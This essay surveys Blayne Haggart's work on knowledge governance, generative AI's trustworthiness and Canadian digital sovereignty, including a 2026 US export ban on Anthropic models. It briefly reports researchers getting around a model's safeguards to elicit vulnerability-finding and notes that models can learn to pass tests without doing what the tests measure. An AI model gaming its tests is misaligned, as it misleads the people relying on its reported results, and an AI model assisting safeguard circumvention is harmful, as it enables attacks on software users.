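# Blayne Haggart on digital sovereignty, knowledge governance and Canadian AI regulation

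## Haggart's career and theory of knowledge as power

Blayne Haggart is a Canadian political scientist who studies how control over knowledge, especially data and intellectual property (IP), produces economic and political power. IP consists of legal rights, such as copyright and patents, that let an owner exclude others from using an idea or work. Haggart first studied copyright treaties, then moved on to data, internet platforms and artificial intelligence. His research is relevant to AI policy because developers build AI systems from other people's writing, images and recorded behaviour, then hold the results as their own property. In his earlier work on songs and smart cities, Haggart was already asking who may collect such material and who may own what is made from it.

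Haggart worked as a journalist and as an economist with the Parliamentary Information and Research Service, the research arm of Canada's Library of Parliament, before entering academia, according to the contributor page at the blog Duck of Minerva, *Blayne Haggart*. Haggart then earned a doctorate in political science at Carleton University. Haggart is now professor and department chair at Brock University in St. Catharines, Ontario, and a senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, according to Brock's page *Blayne Haggart*. Much of Haggart's later work, including the theory described below, was developed jointly with Natasha Tusikov of York University in Toronto.

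### Copyfight and the politics of copyright

In *Copyfight*, Haggart (2014) followed two copyright treaties from their negotiation into national politics in the United States, Canada and Mexico, and interviewed policymakers and experts in all three countries. Members of the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, concluded the treaties in 1996 to adapt copyright to the internet. The treaties oblige countries to protect digital locks, software that stops users from copying or opening a file, but they require only "adequate" protection and let each legislature decide how to provide it.

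The three countries ended up with different copyright rules. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, passed in 1998, outlaws most breaking of digital locks, even where the copying itself would be legal, and shields internet companies from liability if they take material down when a rights holder complains. Canada signed the treaties in 1997 but did not pass a law to implement them until 2012, after three earlier bills had failed. The Canadian act protects locks almost as strictly, but it requires internet providers only to forward complaints to their customers and widens the exceptions for education, parody and satire. Mexico still had no general rules on digital locks when the book appeared.

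Haggart worked within historical institutionalism, which explains policy by how existing institutions shape later choices. According to the publisher's description at 49th Shelf, he concluded that Washington does not hold all the power, that small countries can set their own copyright policy, and that growing public interest might turn even the United States away from ever-stronger protection. If one treaty could yield three different laws, then legislators and lobbies, rather than technology or economic necessity, had determined the content of copyright, and others could change it.

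Later events have weakened the hopeful part of that conclusion. Haggart and Tusikov (2023) note in *The New Knowledge* that Canada lengthened its copyright term in 2022 from fifty to seventy years after the author's death because the 2018 trade agreement with the United States and Mexico required it. Mexico wrote its rules on digital locks in 2020 under the same agreement. A small country has room to manoeuvre over the wording of a copyright treaty, but much less once the United States ties copyright to access to its market. By 2023 Haggart and Tusikov described the international trend as almost entirely towards more protection.

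### Strange's knowledge structure

*The New Knowledge* extends the lesson about copyright into a general theory of power. Chapter 2 bases this theory on the work of Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy. Strange distinguished relational power, the ability to make someone do what they otherwise would not, from structural power, the ability to set the conditions under which everyone else operates. She identified four main sources of structural power: security, production, finance and knowledge. The knowledge structure consists of the arrangements that determine what counts as knowledge, who may hold it and who may use it. No source is inherently more important than the others, so which one dominates depends on historical circumstances.

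Haggart and Tusikov extend this scheme by splitting power in the knowledge structure into regulation, which covers rules on access and use, and legitimation, which settles whose expertise people believe. They also treat IP and data, which most scholars study separately, as two forms of the same thing. They take the idea that states and leading firms form a single working alliance from the Canadian theorist Robert Cox, and call the present version the "information-imperium state". They argue that knowledge has recently overtaken finance and manufacturing as a route to power, and trace the change to three American decisions: to put strong IP rights at the centre of trade policy from the 1970s on, to develop the internet commercially in the 1990s, and to respond to the attacks of September 11, 2001 with mass surveillance.

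Chapter 3's criterion for calling a structure dominant is that its logic should have reshaped the others. The main example is trade agreements. They once served to lower tariffs, but since the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) of 1995 they have also required members to enforce IP, which restricts the movement of knowledge.

In Chapter 1, Haggart and Tusikov use "information" for the world as it is and "knowledge" for human interpretations of it. A heartbeat is information, for example, but a pulse reading is knowledge because someone chose to measure that and not something else. Data is therefore knowledge, partial and made by people with purposes, which is why they reject what the media scholar José van Dijck calls dataism, the belief that enough data gives an objective picture of the world without theory or interpretation.

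### From ownership to rents and surveillance

The economic argument starts from the fact that one person can sing a song without taking it from anyone else, and it is hard to stop others from singing it too. Copyright lets one holder decide who may copy or perform the song, and a digital lock imposes similar limits by technical means. Haggart and Tusikov argue that rules always govern knowledge, even if the only rule is a taboo against one comedian stealing another's act. They therefore see a choice between sets of rules that favour different people, where many critics of copyright see the loss of a natural freedom. Their example is hip-hop. The Beastie Boys built *Paul's Boutique* (1989) from snippets of other songs. The scholars Kembrew McLeod and Peter DiCola estimate that the group would have lost US$19.8 million on the album under the stricter copyright rules that came afterwards. Musicians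 kept working under those rules but made different music, and the change disproportionately harmed Black American artists, for whom borrowing is an important tradition.

The right to exclude others lets an owner collect rent, which in economics means payment above what a competitive market would allow. Rents on knowledge can grow large because new knowledge builds on old knowledge, so whoever owns an early piece can charge others to use it or refuse them. According to the economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine, James Watt used his patent to block improvements to the steam engine for years. To describe the modern form of these rents, Haggart and Tusikov rely on the political economist Herman Mark Schwartz. The chip designer Qualcomm takes a royalty of 5 percent of a smartphone's sale price, and Hilton takes 5 percent of the room revenue of hotels that carry its name. Both leave much of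 the physical plant and its workers to other companies.

Schwartz sorts the resulting economy into layers, with owners of IP at the top, owners of expensive equipment or hard-won know-how in the middle, and labour-intensive contractors at the bottom. In 2016 industrial countries took in US$323 billion in IP receipts, while low- and middle-income countries took in US$3 billion, according to the economists Cédric Durand and William Milberg. Schwartz also finds that capital spending by the top American companies fell from 74.5 percent of gross profits in the early 1960s to 45.8 percent in 2014–2018. This is consistent with the claim that firms living on rents have little reason to invest, but equally consistent with shareholder pressure to pay profits out. Haggart and Tusikov claim only that strong IP is "at least a partial driver" of slow growth. The hierarchy can also change, and they cite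 research in which China's share of the world's rents from intangible assets rose from 6 percent in 2000 to more than 19 percent in 2019.

The last step leads to surveillance. Collecting data requires observing something, and enforcing IP requires watching for infringers. Companies and security agencies cannot tell in advance which records will be valuable, so they gather more than they need. For three months in 2017, General Motors logged the radio listening of about 90,000 drivers in Los Angeles and Chicago, minute by minute, "just because we could", as one of its directors told a newspaper. Part of this step is true by definition, since chapter 4 counts both soil sensors and wiretaps as surveillance. The claim about how much data organizations gather is open to dispute. The evidence for it consists of cases like General Motors, which show the temptation to gather extra data more clearly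 than they show how many firms give in to it.

### What "monopoly" means, and how data differs from IP

In IP law, a monopoly is an exclusive right over one work, invention or sign, limited by exceptions and, for patents and copyright, by time. A novelist with a monopoly on one novel still competes with every other novelist. Haggart and Tusikov also use the word for dominance of a whole market, as when a company holds so many overlapping patents on mobile phones that no newcomer can enter without paying. An exclusive right leads to this kind of dominance only where rivals and buyers lack a good substitute, which has to be shown for each industry.

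In Canada and the United States, no general law makes a bare fact the property of whoever records it. A company controls data mainly by keeping the records on its own servers. Its terms of service give it permission to collect them, and trade secrecy and copyright protect the software around them. Unlike a patent owner, who must publish the invention and loses the right after about twenty years, the holder of a private dataset never has to publish it and faces no expiry date. But a rival with its own sensors may lawfully take the same readings, whereas a patent owner can stop even someone who invents the same thing independently.

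Rivals and public authorities often have no way to take the data a company holds. Cities used to keep their own records of who ran hotels and rooming houses. The legal scholar Teresa Scassa found that the rental platform Airbnb, by treating its users' data as its property, left officials without enough information for zoning and taxation. They could bargain with the company, compel it to share the data, or do without. Haggart and Tusikov are right that the struggle over control is much the same for intellectual property and data, but the remedies differ because a shorter copyright term would not give those officials the data they need.

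### Decommodification

Haggart and Tusikov's proposed answer draws on Karl Polanyi, who argued in *The Great Transformation* (1944) that markets treat land, labour and money as commodities although nobody produced them for sale. Polanyi called them fictitious commodities and warned that a society that forgot they were fictitious would destroy itself. Minimum wages, pollution laws and bankruptcy courts exist to limit such markets. Haggart and Tusikov add knowledge to Polanyi's three fictitious commodities. They propose decommodification, meaning that governments should stop treating knowledge only as something to buy and sell, and should regulate it to serve the people and communities who create it.

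Haggart and Tusikov contrast this with two strategies they see in use. "Knowledge feudalism", the American strategy, combines strong IP rights with free movement of data across borders, which suits those who already own valuable knowledge. Countries that own little respond with "digital economic nationalism", in which the state helps domestic firms acquire IP and data and keep them in the country. Haggart and Tusikov find this response reasonable but limited, because it changes who owns knowledge but still treats it as a commodity.

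Haggart and Tusikov want governments to routinely grant compulsory licences, which let others make a patented product for a set fee without the owner's consent, for medicines in a pandemic and for clean-energy technology. Governments would also stop extending IP rights and roll them back where they could. Their suggestions on data include collecting no more than a task requires, exempting children from online collection, breaking up dominant platforms and turning some critical ones into public utilities. Chapter 9 adds forms of collective control, such as Salus Coop in Barcelona, whose members pool their health data for non-profit research that openly shares its results. Haggart and Tusikov do not propose making all knowledge free. They support Indigenous peoples' claims to authority over data about themselves against advocates of open data, and those peoples may want sacred knowledge closed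 to outsiders.

Polanyi's analogy fits some kinds of knowledge better than others. People walk down streets and have heartbeats whether or not anyone buys the resulting data. But Disney spent US$317 million on *The Last Jedi* in order to sell it, and drug companies fund trials for the same reason. Haggart and Tusikov acknowledge that knowledge can be expensive to create even when it is cheap to copy. They respond by citing the economist Petra Moser's historical finding that most innovation in countries with patent laws took place outside the patent system, and Mariana Mazzucato's argument that governments pay for the riskiest research. This weakens the general case for strong IP, though an average across industries is weak evidence about those that depend most on patents, such as pharmaceuticals.

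### Sidewalk Toronto, 2017 to 2020

Tusikov told YFile, York University's news site, that a property development prompted the book. In October 2017 Waterfront Toronto, a public agency, chose Sidewalk Labs to plan Quayside, twelve acres of underused industrial land on the city's eastern waterfront. Google had created Sidewalk Labs in 2015, and by October 2017 Alphabet owned both companies. The plans included heated sidewalks, self-driving vehicles, robots to remove garbage through tunnels, and sensors to track pedestrians, cyclists and traffic. The prime minister, the premier of Ontario and the mayor welcomed the choice of Sidewalk Labs.

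Haggart and Tusikov watched the first public meeting by live stream and objected that the discussion was all about sidewalks and hardly covered who would control the data and IP. Sidewalk Labs proposed a data trust, an independent body that would approve and oversee all data collection in the district. Sean McDonald, an expert on such trusts, called the company "openly vague" about how it would work. The company promised only its "best efforts" to store the data in Canada, and some experts thought that a firm requirement might breach the new North American trade agreement. Its intentions for IP were clearer. In a leaked procurement document, the company asked design partners to sign over all rights in their work, including the right to sell it worldwide, or, failing that, to grant an exclusive, royalty-free licence.

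Canadian politicians expected Sidewalk Labs' Toronto project to work like the American car plants of the last century, which brought wages and a parts industry. Haggart and Tusikov thought this was a mistake, because a company like Google employs far fewer people and can move its IP and data out of the country, leaving little behind. They also asked why anyone believed Sidewalk Labs could build a neighbourhood. Its only completed project was a set of Wi-Fi kiosks in New York, and it estimated that its Toronto plans would cost C$39 billion. They attributed the politicians' confidence to legitimation, meaning that officials had come to accept skill with data as expertise in everything.

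The opposition included both people who feared surveillance and people who wanted the rents to go to Canadian firms. Jim Balsillie, the former co-chief executive of BlackBerry and founder of CIGI, was a prominent critic, and Haggart and Tusikov thank him in the book for support and insights. In November 2019 the critics won concessions from Sidewalk Labs, which agreed to share a percentage of revenue from technologies tested at Quayside and to give Canadians access to its patents registered anywhere in the world. It had first offered access only to patents registered in Canada.

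Six months later the company abandoned the project, citing the economic uncertainty of the pandemic. Haggart and Tusikov point instead to changed priorities within Google and the company's failure to secure land beyond the original twelve acres. They also say activists slowed the approvals and exposed the project's flaws. The dispute over knowledge was therefore one cause among several, and perhaps not the decisive one. The leaked contract terms are good evidence of what the company wanted, but the district was never built, so nobody can say how much value would have left Toronto.

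### Legal control, scale and network effects

An economist could accept most of these facts but rely much less on law to explain them. Software and data cost a great deal to assemble and little to reuse, which favours the largest producer. Many services also have network effects, meaning that each user gains when others join. Dan Ciuriak, an economist whom Haggart and Tusikov quote in chapter 2, argues that firms can work around patents but not around a lack of data, and that those with access to data gain a powerful advantage by having smarter AI. On this account, big technology companies would dominate even under weak IP laws.

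Some of the book's material favours the rival account. Chapter 4 concedes that open data mostly helps large companies because they have the staff and computers to exploit it, so they keep their advantage even though nobody is denied access. Chapter 9 reports that cooperatives of drivers and hosts struggle against Uber and Airbnb. It attributes this to the companies' network effects and the venture capital that lets them undercut on price, not to patents.

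Haggart and Tusikov could reply with their observation in chapter 3 that IP lets an owner decide which other products may connect to its own. Network effects lock users in only if rivals cannot connect, and the law partly determines whether they can. Telephone companies had network effects too, until regulators made them carry one another's calls. This preserves the claim that rules matter, but the relevant rule is then the absence of a duty to connect, and weakening patents or copyright would not by itself create that duty.

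The two accounts divide the economy between them fairly well. Legal exclusion, not network effects, explains the profits of Nike or a drug company. Scale and connection matter more for search engines, social networks and ride-hailing, where the break-ups and public utilities that Haggart and Tusikov mention in chapter 2 would probably do more than any reform of IP. Their category of knowledge is wide enough to cover both cases, and they also read the American restrictions of October 2022 on China's access to advanced semiconductors as an exercise of power over knowledge. Chip designs are IP, but the restrictions also hurt because very few factories can make such chips, which in Strange's scheme is power over production. Treating both as knowledge makes it hard to judge whether a country like Canada would gain more from owning patents or computing plants.

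## Generative AI and what counts as knowledge

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions in fluent prose, in November 2022. Early the next year, Haggart published two essays against treating its answers as knowledge. He makes two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that a reader has no good reason to believe what such a program writes. The second is that a society that believes it anyway changes who counts as an expert, which benefits the companies that own the data and the models.

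### Checking sources and checking claims

Sciences Po in Paris and many Australian universities banned ChatGPT soon after its release, and academic publishers refused to list it as a co-author. In *Blayne Haggart discusses concerns about new ChatGPT chatbot*, an essay first written for The Conversation, Haggart called the bans proportionate. He worried less about cheating than about why anyone should trust the program's output.

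The argument starts with why people trust science and journalism. Scientists collect evidence and evaluate it by methods others can inspect. Reporters investigate and cite sources, and an academic who writes an opinion column without footnotes can still name the works behind it. Reporters make mistakes, but journalism keeps its authority because readers trust its method, and a few bad stories do not discredit that method.

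Developers train a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, on a huge body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. The model then writes by producing likely words one after another. Haggart compares it to the autocomplete function in email. Autocomplete finishes the phrase "We finish each other's" with "sentences" because that word usually follows, without anyone having observed anything.

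Haggart concludes that two identical sentences can deserve different amounts of trust, because their authority depends on how the writer arrived at them. ChatGPT's sentence rests only on the statistical fact that certain words tend to follow one another, which a reader cannot look up. A professor who pastes the output into a column is therefore making an argument from authority, asking readers to accept a statement because of who seems to stand behind it. The professor also misleads readers, because they cannot tell the program's paragraphs from the professor's own.

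This argument conflates verifying where a sentence came from with verifying whether it is true. In early 2023, readers usually couldn't trace ChatGPT's sentences to a source, but they could always check whether the sentences were true, even if doing so was laborious. Haggart partly concedes this when he asks whether a writer who used the program had compared its output with actual sources. A writer who had done so would be relying on those sources, and the argument from authority would disappear. The essay's stronger claim, that ChatGPT's processes "give us no way to verify its truthfulness", therefore does not follow. Philosophers of science have long distinguished how someone gets an idea from how others justify it. August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream, but chemists accepted it because it explained their experiments.

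In *Truth, Verification and LLMs*, Joe Slater, a co-author of "ChatGPT Is Bullshit", makes a similar case that avoids this problem. He says that a language model is not a source for truth because it does not check anything against the real world, and that people who rely on it heavily for research are failing in their own "verification duties". On his account, the fault lies with the user who skips the check, which a more careful user could still make.

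Even careful users have difficulty judging what chatbots tell them. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus surveyed the strategies people use to judge more familiar sources and argued that chatbots present a new kind of problem. One difficulty is that a chatbot's writing can be just as polished when it is wrong, whereas a person who doesn't understand a subject often writes about it vaguely or clumsily.

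Many chatbots and search engines now attach links to their answers, which meets part of Haggart's complaint. But ADM+S, an Australian research centre that studies automated decision-making, notes evidence that AI search engines sometimes cite pages that do not contain the information in question. Few readers would notice these errors, because few follow the links. According to 404 Media's *Google's AI Is Destroying Search, the Internet, and Your Brain*, the Pew Research Center followed the browsing of 900 American adults and found that only 1 percent of Google searches led to a click on a link in the AI summary. This is weak evidence about what people believe, since many searches are trivial, but it suggests that readers seldom check the sources. Professionals also fail to check them. Open Forum's *AI 'nothingburgers'* (2026) mentions invented references in a report by the consulting firm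 Deloitte and in dozens of papers at a leading AI conference.

### Dataism and the new experts

Haggart discusses the claim about power in the other essay, "ChatGPT Strikes at the Heart of the Scientific World View", which he wrote for CIGI. He summarized the essay in *Article of possible interest*, a post to a mailing list for internet researchers. He argued that the reaction to ChatGPT showed dataist views becoming more entrenched and weakening scientific thinking based on evidence, theory and method. In the process, people were redefining what they consider knowledge and whom they consider experts.

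In 2014, van Dijck described dataism as a faith in data as an objective picture of the world. That description concerned online media and the hope of using them to measure and track human behaviour. In chapter 5 of *The New Knowledge*, Haggart and Tusikov widen the term to data of every kind. They describe a dataist as someone who thinks that, with enough records, correlations provide all the understanding anyone needs. For example, theories about what drives suicide rates become unnecessary on this view, and so do the people who spent years learning them.

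An urban planner's authority comes from a deep understanding of cities. Haggart and Tusikov say the new expert has "a technician's authority", which requires only the ability to operate the systems that collect and sort data, whatever the data is about. They compare this change to the Enlightenment, when scientists replaced priests as the people others trusted for knowledge.

Their examples come largely from the pandemic. In March 2020 President Trump announced that Google was building a national website to screen people for Covid-19 and schedule tests. In fact Verily, a sister company of Google with little background in clinical medicine, had just begun work on a small pilot for the San Francisco Bay Area. By the end of the year its tool had contributed to less than 1 percent of American tests. That December, Stanford's medical centre used an algorithm to decide which staff to vaccinate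 first. The resulting list included administrators and doctors working remotely, but only a handful of frontline staff. Administrators blamed "a very complex algorithm", although people had chosen the factors it used.

The Stanford case shows how an appeal to an algorithm can hide a human decision. The Verily case is weaker evidence of an ideology, because a government short of tests might have welcomed any large company that offered to help.

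In *Blayne Haggart discusses pitfalls of using AI to power Google search*, Haggart (2024) extended the argument to AI Overviews, the model-written answers that Google began adding to search results in May 2024. Users soon reported advice to put glue in pizza sauce and to eat one small rock a day. Haggart argued that the model was producing statistically probable text, as it always does, and had no means of evaluating whether the text was true, so these were not errors in the usual sense. Haggart called Google's view anti-scientific because it leaves out validity (how we know that something is true) and reliability (whether others can replicate the result). Haggart saw the same view in ordinary Google search, which ranks pages by how many and which other pages link to them, whereas a librarian would use expert judgment.

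Dataism describes that ranking system better than it describes a language model. Van Dijck was writing about the traces people leave online, which a dataist reads without any theory. A language model's training text is full of theories, because chemists and historians wrote some of it, and a user who asks about benzene may well get a chemist's explanation. The point about experts applies more easily to language models, because the user now turns to a technology company for the explanation and may never learn which chemists it came from.

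### Hype, and outputs that "can never be trusted"

Haggart and Tusikov see hype as one way technologists gain this standing. They cite the historian Jill Lepore, who observes that calling a product "AI" or "predictive" has become a way to raise venture capital in the United States, helped by a credulous press and a government reluctant to oversee the industry. By 2024 Haggart was writing of a "generative AI frenzy" that ChatGPT had set off.

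In November 2025 Haggart and Tusikov took a harder line in Policy Options, a Canadian public-policy magazine. They objected that Ottawa used "AI" as an umbrella term for many data-driven technologies, some of them unobjectionable. They called generative AI, which produces text or images, "an unproven technology" and wrote, "By design, its outputs can never be trusted." They worried mostly about American control, public services and weak regulation. Neither the article nor Haggart's two essays in The Conversation discuss AI safety in the sense of advanced systems escaping human control or causing a catastrophe.

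Evidence can change the verdict "unproven", but "by design" and "never" rule that out, so those claims depend entirely on the earlier argument that statistical text cannot earn trust. Weather forecasts are statistical too, and people rely on them because forecasters can show how often they have been right. Researchers can measure a language model's error rate in the same way, which would come close to meeting Haggart's own standard of reliability. A good record would justify some confidence in a model's text, though less than a source the reader can open, because an average error rate does not show which sentences are false.

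The description of the technology is also out of date. After training a model on text, developers now use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for answers that pass a test, such as a correct solution to an equation or a program that runs. The model still produces words by probability, but in subjects with good tests this training has made correct answers more probable. However, a model can learn to pass a test without doing what the test was meant to measure.

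### Computer-checked proofs in 2026

Mathematics is the clearest test of the claim about reliability. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Haggart wrote in 2023 that generative AI programs repackage other people's work as if it were new. The new proofs build on earlier mathematics, as all proofs do, but they settle questions nobody had been able to answer.

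The Xena Project (2026), a group that promotes checking proofs by computer, reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* that about 45 percent of OpenAI's papers came with proof code that a computer can check. Lean is a language for writing theorems and their proofs as code. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, and it applies the same rules whether a professor or a language model wrote the code. Someone still has to confirm that the theorem in the code matches the one in the paper, but that is usually much less work than checking a long proof by hand.

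The authority of these papers does not depend on how the author produced the text. A mathematician who knows nothing about the model, or thinks it is a glorified autocomplete, can still have excellent grounds for accepting the theorem. Papers without such code need human readers to check them. OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts over a sign error the day after posting them.

Haggart could fairly answer that all this confirms the first premise of the 2023 essay, that science earns trust through open methods of evaluating evidence. Lean is about as open a method as anyone has devised, and mathematicians could rely on its check of the proofs instead of on how well they read or on OpenAI's word. No program can check most writing this way. To judge a paragraph about why Sidewalk Labs left Toronto, for instance, a reader has to find the documents, allow for the interests of the people quoted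 and settle for a probable answer. The same is true of most journalism and policy advice, which were Haggart's main concern.

Some leading mathematicians also object, for a different reason. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, declared that AI companies were harming the field by pushing to solve famous problems as a benchmark. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Terence Tao and colleagues (2026) accepted that AI can now solve major problems but called this only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Haggart's 2023 essay ended with a similar warning never to confuse coherence with understanding. But Haggart doubted whether the output was true, while the medallists do not dispute that AI can produce correct solutions. Their statement therefore supports Haggart's view of the purpose of scholarship, but not the claim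 that AI output can never be trusted.

Haggart's argument therefore holds as a rule that writers should check generated text before relying on it or presenting it as expertise. But it is too broad as a judgment on everything a language model produces, because some outputs can be checked conclusively and researchers can measure the track record of others.

### Who gains when the answers are right

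The claim about power does not depend on the models being wrong. A company whose search engine gave only true answers would have more influence over what people know than one whose search engine sometimes gave false ones, because its users would have less reason to look elsewhere. Haggart puts Google's share of Canadian searches in April 2024 at 90 percent. Google also competes for advertising money with the news sites it summarizes, so it gains if readers stay on its own pages. ADM+S reports that 43 percent of AI Overviews link back to Google. In a separate ADM+S article, researchers at the centre describe Google as increasingly both "infrastructure and editor", which is close to Haggart's view.

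In mathematics, the effect on power is mixed. Lean is free, so anyone with the skill can check a proof without relying on OpenAI, and the company gains little power to decide what is true. It does control access, because it has not released the model and can choose which problems to give it. The medallists' complaint suggests that companies are also gaining some influence over which knowledge counts, by making solved problems the measure of success in the field. Where no independent check exists, as with most questions people put to a search engine, the company supplying the answers can more easily control both access to knowledge and what people accept as true.

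It is less certain whether the public has accepted technology companies as experts in everything. In an August 2025 Leger poll that Haggart and Tusikov cite in Policy Options, 64 percent of respondents said they might trust AI for simple household tasks, but only 36 percent for health advice and 31 percent for legal help. People who believed that skill with data amounts to expertise in everything would not draw that distinction. However, the Pew figures on unopened links suggest that the public may be less careful in practice than when answering a poll.

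## Digital sovereignty and who should govern platforms

A company that supplies a country's search engine or AI models can withdraw them, and its home government can order it to. Haggart's remedy is digital sovereignty, a state's effective control over the software, data and digital services its society depends on. Canadian politicians and technology companies enthusiastically adopted the word "sovereignty" in 2025, and Haggart complained in an essay for The Conversation that few words had been misused as much.

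### Control, location and ownership

Haggart defines sovereignty as a state's ability to control what happens within its borders and what crosses them. Data residency is much weaker, requiring only that data be stored on machines inside the country, whoever runs them. Domestic ownership puts a Canadian company in charge of the machines, but that company may still depend on American software. Haggart does not call for self-sufficiency, which would mean making everything at home, because countries benefit from access to expertise and resources they lack.

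In early December 2025, Microsoft promised to invest more than C$7.5 billion over two years in Canadian digital and AI infrastructure and to "stand up to defend" the country's digital sovereignty. It also promised to commit in its contracts to challenging any government demand for Canadian data where it had legal grounds. Haggart replied that Microsoft could not deliver this protection. In Brock University's *Microsoft's investment in Canadian AI infrastructure puts data at risk*, Haggart said that sovereignty depends on which company runs the servers and that "if you don't control the software, you don't control the data."

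The legal obstacle is the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that lets US authorities demand data held by US companies, even when it is stored abroad. In June 2025 a French Senate committee asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that data would not go to the US government without France's approval. Carniaux said he could not, but added that no such transfer had ever happened.

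US officials can use the Act to obtain data only with a legal order that targets particular data in connection with a specific crime, according to Zhang (2026) in *From Sovereignty to Control*, a paper for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington. A company can contest such an order, as Microsoft says it will. But Microsoft chooses which orders to contest and US courts decide the outcome, so it could lose even if it contests an order in good faith.

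Haggart considers the law only part of the problem. Tusikov uses the term "shadow regulation" for informal government pressure on private companies to do more than the law requires. For example, officials might ask a payment company, without a new law or court order, to stop serving websites they suspect of selling counterfeits. Tusikov found that governments have even used such pressure to obtain policies that elected legislators had rejected. Haggart argues that American technology companies are especially open to pressure because Washington buys their products and negotiates international agreements on their behalf. A contract that requires Microsoft to contest legal demands does not protect against these informal requests.

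### Encryption on foreign clouds

Zhang agrees with Haggart that control matters more than the location of servers, but thinks Canadians can keep control of their data on an American cloud. If a hospital encrypts its records and keeps the only key, the cloud company cannot hand over a readable copy, whether it receives a court order or a quiet request. Zhang would write this arrangement into government contracts, along with audit rights and the ability to move data to another supplier, and would reserve the strictest controls for defence, intelligence and classified systems.

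Encryption works well for stored files but less well for AI services, because a model running on someone else's computer ordinarily has to read a document to summarize it. Special hardware can shield data during processing, but the customer has to trust whoever makes and runs the hardware. Encrypting files also leaves much of the metadata exposed, such as who logged in and when, and Haggart lists metadata among the things the US government might seek.

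Zhang also argues that the danger is small. Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud division have disclosed no case of giving US law enforcement a Canadian business's cloud content, despite tens of thousands of demands worldwide. By contrast, attackers linked to China compromised at least 20 Canadian government networks over four years. These figures are reassuring about ordinary police requests but are poor evidence about intelligence gathering, where secrecy rules limit what companies may publish. Haggart's main example of what can go wrong is intelligence gathering, specifically the surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013.

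Encryption keeps outsiders from reading data, but it cannot stop a supplier from turning off the service.

### The June 2026 cutoff

Haggart warned in the essay that political pressure on American companies could include "cutting off our access to their products or limiting their functionality." Within months, a US order did this to two AI models.

On June 9, 2026, the US developer Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of organizations working on cyber defence. Three days later, the US Commerce Department used national-security export controls to bar all foreign nationals from accessing either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the order applied even to Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it shut the models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check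 nationality in real time.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, but it trained a new filter to block the technique. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

Prime Minister Mark Carney quickly drew a lesson close to Haggart's. He said on June 14 that nobody had done anything wrong, but "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this" (Gillies, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney says US AI restrictions underscore risks*).

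The episode supports the central part of Haggart's warning. Canadians immediately lost a service because of a decision in which Ottawa had no say, and neither a local data centre nor an encryption key would have prevented the loss. Washington also decided who regained access first. A set of US organizations won approval on June 26 to use Mythos again. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security had gained access to Mythos just over a week before the ban, and it was still unclear on July 2 whether it had regained that access, according to Riehl (2026), in *Canadians can once again access Anthropic's Fable after US lifts ban*.

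In other ways the case is milder than the one Haggart feared. Americans lost the models too, Anthropic's less powerful models kept working, and the interruption lasted less than three weeks. The stated reason was a security flaw, and there is no sign that Washington wanted a concession from Canada. Haggart's argument relies heavily on Donald Trump's contempt for other countries' sovereignty, but a friendlier president might have issued a similar order. This makes Canada's dependence harder to dismiss as temporary. It also weakens Haggart's case for preferring European suppliers, since European governments have security concerns too.

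That month, OpenAI also released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small set of approved customers after the US government asked it to, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). This looks like shadow regulation in Tusikov's sense, because the company complied with an informal request.

Canadians would have been safer with a model they could run themselves. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model for anyone to download, and a copy on a Canadian machine keeps working whatever the developer's government decides. Axios reported that Chinese open-weight models already rivalled Claude Opus 4.8, one of the weaker models that Anthropic had kept online. So Canadians had a fallback, though it was somewhat less capable and also came from abroad.

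### What Canada can afford

Jaxson Khan and Sean Mullin, senior fellows at the University of Toronto's Munk School, argue that Canadians put too much emphasis on AI sovereignty. They prefer "jurisdictional sovereignty", in which local rules bind foreign suppliers, and would reserve domestically owned systems for national-security data. In a webinar reported by Lowey (2026) in *Push for sovereign AI in Canada masks the real issues*, Khan said a "domestic walled garden" would cost C$5 billion to C$10 billion, compared with the C$2.3 billion in the federal AI strategy. Khan and Mullin's models are France and Germany, but Microsoft's own witness in France could not give the guarantee, so local rules alone are not enough.

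Bruce Tong, a former banker who writes on AI and public finance, suggests in Policy Options that Canada should keep using foreign suppliers but make sure it can leave them. Each contract for a critical public service would set aside part of its value for moving to another supplier and for emergency capacity. A hospital could then drop an AI vendor without interrupting patient care.

Haggart is closer to these critics than the argument over independence suggests, having told the reporter Maisha Hasan that the alternatives need not be Canadian and that the aim should be to work with partners Canada can trust. They disagree over how much to replace. Haggart's examples include the email and word processing that public servants and the military use every day, and France and Germany are already building a substitute for Google Docs. Haggart admits that replacing American systems would be expensive,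 but gives no figure in the essay or the interviews. Khan's objection about cost is therefore strongest for frontier models and the computers that run them, and much weaker for office software.

Excluding American suppliers could also hurt Canada's trade. According to Zhang, the United States has already objected to Ottawa's plans to buy a sovereign cloud. In a talk to federal public servants, part of the Canada School of Public Service's *The New Economy Series* (2020), Haggart had already warned that the data rules in the new North American trade agreement would make it harder to write digital policy that suited Canada.

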